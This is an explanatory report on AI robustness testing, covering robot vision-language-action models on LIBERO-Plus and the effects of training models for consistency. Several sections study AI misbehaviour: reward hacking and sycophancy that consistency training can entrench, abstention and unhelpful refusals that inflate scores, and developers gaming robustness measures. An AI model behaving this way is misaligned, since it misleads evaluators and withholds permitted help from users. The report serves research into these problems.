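Robots face changes that have no equivalent in text. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting orange juice in a basket. The best models now complete over 95% of the tasks.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) turns the 40 LIBERO tasks into 10,030 variants, or about 250 per task. As *DIVA* (2026) describes the standard test, a model trains only on the ordinary tasks and then attempts each variant once. The changes cover seven areas:

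- the position, angle or field of view of the camera
- the starting pose of the robot arm
- the wording of the instruction, for example "grasp" for "pick up", in an example from *Libra-VLA* (2026)
- the lighting
- the background and surface textures
- noise or blur in the images
- the layout of objects, including extra objects and moved targets

An all-correct score would be useless with so many variants, because even a model with an independent 99% chance of solving each one would solve all 250 only about 8% of the time. Researchers therefore report average accuracy for each kind of change. The table shows MCF-Proto, from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), and ABot-M0, from *RoboSeed* (2026). The last row combines two kinds of change.

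| Change | Variants | MCF-Proto | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's starting pose | 1,550 | 66.0% | 60.8% |
| Camera | 1,599 | 69.7% | 65.7% |
| Instruction | 1,537 | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| Background | 1,076 | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| Lighting | 1,142 | 98.3% | 94.9% |
| Image noise and object layout | 3,126 | 83.1% | 84.8% |

ABot-M0 completed 96.75% of the ordinary tasks and 80.0% of the variants overall. Changes in geometry reduced success far more than changes in appearance. One explanation, from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, is that many models express movements in fixed coordinates. If the camera or the arm moves, the same intended movement requires different numbers, and the model has to work out the conversion from unfamiliar images.

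*RoboSeed* warns against reading the rows as a strict ranking, because the kinds of change differ in difficulty. There is no common scale for comparing a camera movement with a change in brightness. A person steering the arm using the view from a moved camera might also struggle at first, so human results would help separate brittleness from difficulty here too.

### Memorised movements

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that scores above 90% on LIBERO largely reflect memorised links between scenes and actions, not an understanding of the instructions. High scores on some LIBERO-Plus variants do not refute this, because a robot that replayed a memorised movement without using its cameras would succeed under any lighting and with any wording of the instruction.

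A robot that only replayed memorised movements would be unaffected by a moved camera. These models do much worse when the camera moves, so they must be using the images, although they may still have memorised what to do when an image looks a certain way. Success from new starting poses is better evidence that a model isn't replaying movements. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) completed 96.2% of the variants with new starting poses, 6.5 percentage points more than the next-best model.

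Rewording the instruction cannot test whether a robot understands it, because if the scene always has the same task, a model can ignore the words and still succeed. A better test keeps the scene and changes the request, so that the robot has to put the juice somewhere else. Evaluators of language models began using perturbations that change the answer for the same reason.

### Which changes do most harm, and whether newer systems cope better

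Dividing accuracy after a small change by accuracy before it gives a ratio that can be roughly compared across agents, code and robots. The ratios come from different tasks, so only large differences between them mean much.

| System and test | Change | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on GAIA | Tool faults | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 on GAIA | New tool formats | 96% |
| GPT-5.5 on GAIA | Reworded questions | 91% |
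| Claude Opus 4.7 on git tasks | Answers in JSON | 99% |
| ABot-M0 on LIBERO-Plus | Reworded instructions | 87% |
| ABot-M0 on LIBERO-Plus | Moved camera | 68% |
| ABot-M0 on LIBERO-Plus | New starting pose | 63% |

Strong software agents now lose little performance when the form of their data changes, and more when the wording changes. Robots are affected most by changes in the geometry of the scene. This may be because a software agent can read a renamed field and carry on as before, while a robot with a moved camera has to adjust every movement it makes.

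Newer robot models do better overall. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), an older model, OpenVLA-OFT, completes 71.4% of the LIBERO-Plus variants and π0.5 completes 84.6%. The *ΔWAM* model completes 87.8% of them, compared with 98.2% of the ordinary tasks. Small gaps between these scores are unreliable, because the variants come from only 40 tasks and research groups set up their tests differently. For example, *ΔWAM* reports 85.7% for π0.5 instead of 84.6%. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) reduces this problem by running every model in the same set-up and measuring how far each model's score changes from its normal score.

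A model with a better average can still be very weak against one kind of change. The *ΔWAM* model completed only 60.9% of the variants with a changed camera, 14.9 points behind the best rival. The new model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural* ranked fourth of 14 overall, but changing the camera cut its success rate from 88.6% to 9.8%. That may not matter to someone who can bolt the camera in place, but the model would be almost useless on a robot whose camera sits on a moving base.

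The trend is also upward for software agents, but the newest model in the Princeton study came out in May 2026, before most of the models that led *Humanity's First Exam*. Rabanser and colleagues describe the latest models' gains in handling reworded requests as modest. The most accurate agent on GAIA scored 79.2%, but it lost about 12% of its accuracy when the questions were reworded.

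## What happens when systems are trained or chosen for consistency

Once a penalised score affects which models companies release or buy, developers have a reason to raise it. They can teach a system the method behind a task, train it on the kinds of variation the test uses, push it towards giving the same answer to every variant, or let it decline to answer. Any of these can raise the score, but they don't all make the system more useful.

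### Teaching the method

A system that expresses the number of Maya's pencils as *xy* − *z* before using the specific numbers is unlikely to fail just because the numbers change. *AbstRaL* (2025) trains small language models to reason this way. A larger model picks out the conditions in a problem, the trained model reasons with symbols, and an equation solver computes the answer.

All the models tested, which had up to 8 billion parameters, handled the new names and numbers in GSM-Symbolic better. On a similar benchmark, GSM-Plus, the training almost eliminated the loss from changed numbers. Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, some of the larger models did worse on the original problems but better on the variants, as expected if memory had been helping them with the originals. Some of the improvement may come from the equation solver, which doesn't make mistakes with large numbers,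 so a fair comparison has to give the untrained model the same tools.

### Training on altered prompts

Training can also cause brittleness. In *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to answer questions about images through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer in the requested format and 0 for anything else, so a model that misreads the image gets the same reward as one that answers correctly but leaves out a bracket.

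Their own method scores a response 1 if it is correct, 0 if it is wrong but in the right format, and −1 if it has no answer in that format, plus a very small bonus for being close in meaning. It uses five prompt templates instead of one. It also searches for small, reward-lowering shifts in the model's internal representation of the instructions, and trains the model to respond as it would without them.

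The table averages the published accuracies of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Usual template | New templates | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 49.9% | 38.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 52.2% | 49.2% | 37.4% |
| The same with five templates | 51.5% | 50.4% | 38.0% |
| Tang and colleagues' method | 52.8% | 52.7% | 39.9% |

Ordinary training gained 2.3 points on the familiar template but left the model slightly worse than before on unfamiliar ones. The new method kept nearly all of its gain on unfamiliar templates. Practice with templates gave little protection against other kinds of changes, though. Under those, the model trained with the new method still lost 12.9 points, compared with 14.8 after ordinary training and 11.4 with no training. Some of those changes alter the task, for example by removing the options from multiple-choice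 questions, so part of that loss isn't brittleness.

### Training on the majority answer

Other methods don't need correct answers. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should train for consistency directly, because much of what people want from a model concerns how its answers relate to one another. Flip-Flop Consistency, the method that Hejabi and colleagues developed, works in four steps:

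1. Put each question to the model in several formats (4 to 15 in the experiments).
2. Find the answer that more than half of the formats produce. If there isn't one, skip the question.
3. Train the model to give that answer in every format.
4. Pick the formats in which the model was most confident of the majority answer, and pull its probabilities in the other formats towards theirs.

Across 11 datasets, the method raised a small Qwen model's agreement (the chance that two formats produce the same answer) by 11.6 points and its average F1 score by 8.9 points. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Steps 1 to 3 alone raised F1 by 8.4 points, so the fourth step added only 0.5 points.

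| Dataset | F1 before | F1 after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 35.4 | 70.3 | 50.9% | 77.0% |
| ANLI R1 (whether a statement follows) | 39.2 | 58.4 | 52.3% | 78.9% |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 42.4 | 41.7 | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| WiC (whether a word keeps its meaning) | 11.5 | 10.0 | 85.0% | 87.0% |

On the last two datasets, the model became more consistent and slightly less accurate. These were among the datasets where its majority answers were initially least reliable.

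On four datasets, Hejabi and colleagues trained on some formats and tested on others, and both F1 and agreement improved. In 74 of 80 pairings, training on one dataset raised F1 on a different one. That count slightly overstates how well the gains transfer, because they left out three datasets as training sources after the method had worked poorly on them. All the formats came from one template library, so the results don't cover typos or hostile rewording.

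### How a strict score can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose a model answers 80% of wordings correctly in half of all task families and 40% in the other half, and its wrong answers within a family are all the same. Training it on its most common answer in each family would make it always right in the first half and always wrong in the second.

| Measure, with four versions per family | Before | After |
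|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| All-correct score | 21.8% | 50% |
| At least one version correct | 93.4% | 50% |

The all-correct score more than doubles even though the model gets fewer questions right. A user who can tell the two halves apart might still prefer the new model. But in the bad half, the model no longer produces the right answer at all, so neither voting nor a separate checker can recover it. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) also describes this danger, and proves that encouraging a model to explore all answers equally can keep the right answer among its outputs but can't overturn a wrong majority.

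System B gets each wording right 90% of the time, so its majority answer would nearly always be correct. The same training could therefore raise its number of complete families from 66 to almost 100.

### When the majority is wrong

In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) drew the same chart data in eight styles, which guarantees that the correct answer stays the same, and trained a model on its own majority answers to 250 charts. When they tested it on two types of chart it had not trained on, agreement had risen in all five runs and accuracy had fallen, by 8 to 19 points on single drawings. Other researchers had reported gains from similar training on ordinary images.

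Their explanation depends on how widely the wrong answers are spread. If no single wrong answer gets more than half of the wrong responses, an answer that more than half of the drawings produce must be right, given enough drawings. If all the wrong responses give the same misreading, no level of agreement proves that an answer is right. On charts where the majority was wrong, the most common wrong answer typically made up two-thirds to three-quarters of the wrong responses. Majority training concentrates the errors further, so it weakens agreement as a signal, even though it relies on that signal. The experiment used one model and artificial charts, and the size of the loss varied a lot between runs.

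Stronger models also repeat their mistakes. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found high agreement on a wrong answer in 5.2% of 23,170 observations. In 78% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to all three variants.

Reinforcement learning can exploit agreement more aggressively, by rewarding the model whenever an answer matches its own majority. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that this made a model's answers to competition problems converge faster than training on the true answers, without a matching gain in accuracy. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that majority rewards at first helped only a model with extra mathematical training. Another model improved for a while, then collapsed towards a single output. A small Llama model that had failed to learn this way improved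 after they trained it on worked reasoning, which suggests that majority rewards work best when a model already has a sound method.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) gives a more hopeful account. It argues that wrong votes on single questions matter less than whether the errors across a batch of questions share a common direction. If they don't, rewards based on majority votes can replace verified rewards.

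### Making bad conduct consistent

Consistency training can also reinforce bad behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods on open models deliberately trained to misbehave. Five of the methods train a model on its own outputs. These reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 63% of runs, but reduced sycophancy in only 25%. The other two train a model to respond the same way with and without a misleading cue. They cut reward hacking by about 50 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 10 to 19 points.

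Africa and Mani suggest that the training strengthens whatever behaviour is already stable. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of praise, while reward hacking took many forms. The researchers also trained models on a single output per prompt, without selecting for consistency. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and did not increase sycophancy. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from retraining on the model's own outputs, and the harm from selecting for consistency. In the Llama models, the harm almost disappeared in versions that developers had already tuned with human feedback. The misbehaviour was artificial, so faults that arise naturally may respond differently.

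### Declining to answer

A system can avoid wrong answers by declining to answer. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then learns to decline the 20 it got wrong and 10 of those it got right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 80% to 100%, but its accuracy on all the questions falls to 70%. *REIN* (2026), which trains models to abstain, therefore reports both coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and accuracy on those questions.

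The lower overall score can hide an improvement. In the earlier cost model, a success gains $4, a failure costs $20, and handing a request to a person costs $1. Under that model, the first version loses $80 per 100 requests and the second gains $250.

Some abstentions don't reflect genuine uncertainty. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that models offered an "Unknown" option often chose it for questions they could have marked true or false. On those questions, they chose it in all three repeats 66% of the time, compared with 8% expected by chance. A score that measures only agreement would count this as reliability. Refusals can be just as unhelpful, as Claude Opus 4.6's were on the scrambled competition problems.

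If a variant has no valid answer, though, the model should decline to answer. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) gives models defective tax cases and uses abstention as its main measure of success. A model that gives a defective case the same answer it gave the sound version has missed the defect, but an ordinary consistency test would reward it.

### Controls for empty gains

Reporting accuracy alongside agreement exposes the most obvious cases where consistency rises without real improvement. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewards a model for giving similar answers to paraphrases, and reports both measures to rule out answers that are consistent only because they are generic. Hejabi and colleagues also checked whether their model still separated different kinds of question internally, and it did on the four datasets where they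 could interpret the result.

An evaluator can check whether a system has learned more than how to handle the test's particular variations by holding back whole kinds of perturbation, for example by training on paraphrases and testing on typos. Testing only on new paraphrases is a weaker check. The evaluator must also control for the extra training. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) trained a robot model on 210 phrasings of ten instructions and compared it with a copy given the same amount of training on the original instructions. The paper tested both models on a separate set of phrasings, from the same 250 starting positions.

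Keeping families of test prompts private makes them harder to memorise. Kelly and colleagues published only about 20% of the prompts in *Humanity's First Exam*. A developer can still study the public prompts and write thousands of similar ones, so keeping the rest private hides the answers better than the types of edit.

Finally, the test needs some variants in which a small edit changes the correct answer. A system that has learned to ignore small edits will do well on paraphrases but miss the words "from each box" in the pencil problem.

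### Minimum scores in standards and law

NIST AI 800-2, the US standards institute's draft guide to voluntary practices for benchmark evaluations, mentions sensitivity to prompts but concentrates on capability. In March 2026, researchers at Princeton University, commenting in a personal capacity, urged the institute to make reliability a standard objective. They recommended that evaluators report how performance changes when they vary the inputs, and that nobody present a single run as proof of a reliable capability. They also suggested that reliability thresholds inform deployment decisions, as they do for aircraft, but proposed no numbers.

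Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The article gives no figure and does not mention rewording, so someone still has to choose the pass mark and the task variants.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the minimum should depend on the job. A customer-service agent might need to reach set levels of consistency and predictability before it leaves a trial, while an agent that writes code might face stricter limits on destructive actions. They warn that developers can game the measures and that a good score could be used as an excuse for early release, so they treat a pass as necessary but not sufficient. Because a system that always fails is perfectly consistent, a minimum for consistency also needs a minimum for accuracy.

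### What passing a test can certify

Suppose a buyer tests a system on *n* independent requests drawn at random from real use, and it makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is *q*, the chance of this result is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The buyer can rule out, at 95% confidence, any *q* that makes this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05 gives approximately

*q* = 3 ÷ *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is higher if the buyer allows a few failures.

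| Failures in *n* trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ *n* | About 300 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ *n* | About 475 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ *n* | About 630 |

A test this strict also rejects good systems. If the buyer requires 300 successes in a row, a system that fails once in 200 requests will pass only 22% of the time, even though its failure rate is half what the buyer would accept. A system that fails once in 1,000 will pass 74% of the time. A longer test that allows a few failures rejects fewer good systems.

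Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing, but a supplier who submits 20 such systems, or one system 20 times, has a 64% chance of at least one pass. Fresh private questions don't prevent this. The buyer has to limit the number of attempts or require a longer run of successes after each failure.

The trials must also be independent, so for a brittleness test *n* is closer to the number of families than to the number of answers. A perfect result on all 136 families of *Humanity's First Exam* would show only that the system would fail at least once in fewer than about 2.2% of similar families, given the same number of attempts at each.

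Any limit applies only to the system and requests the buyer tested. For example, passing at high reasoning effort would not justify using the same model at low effort.
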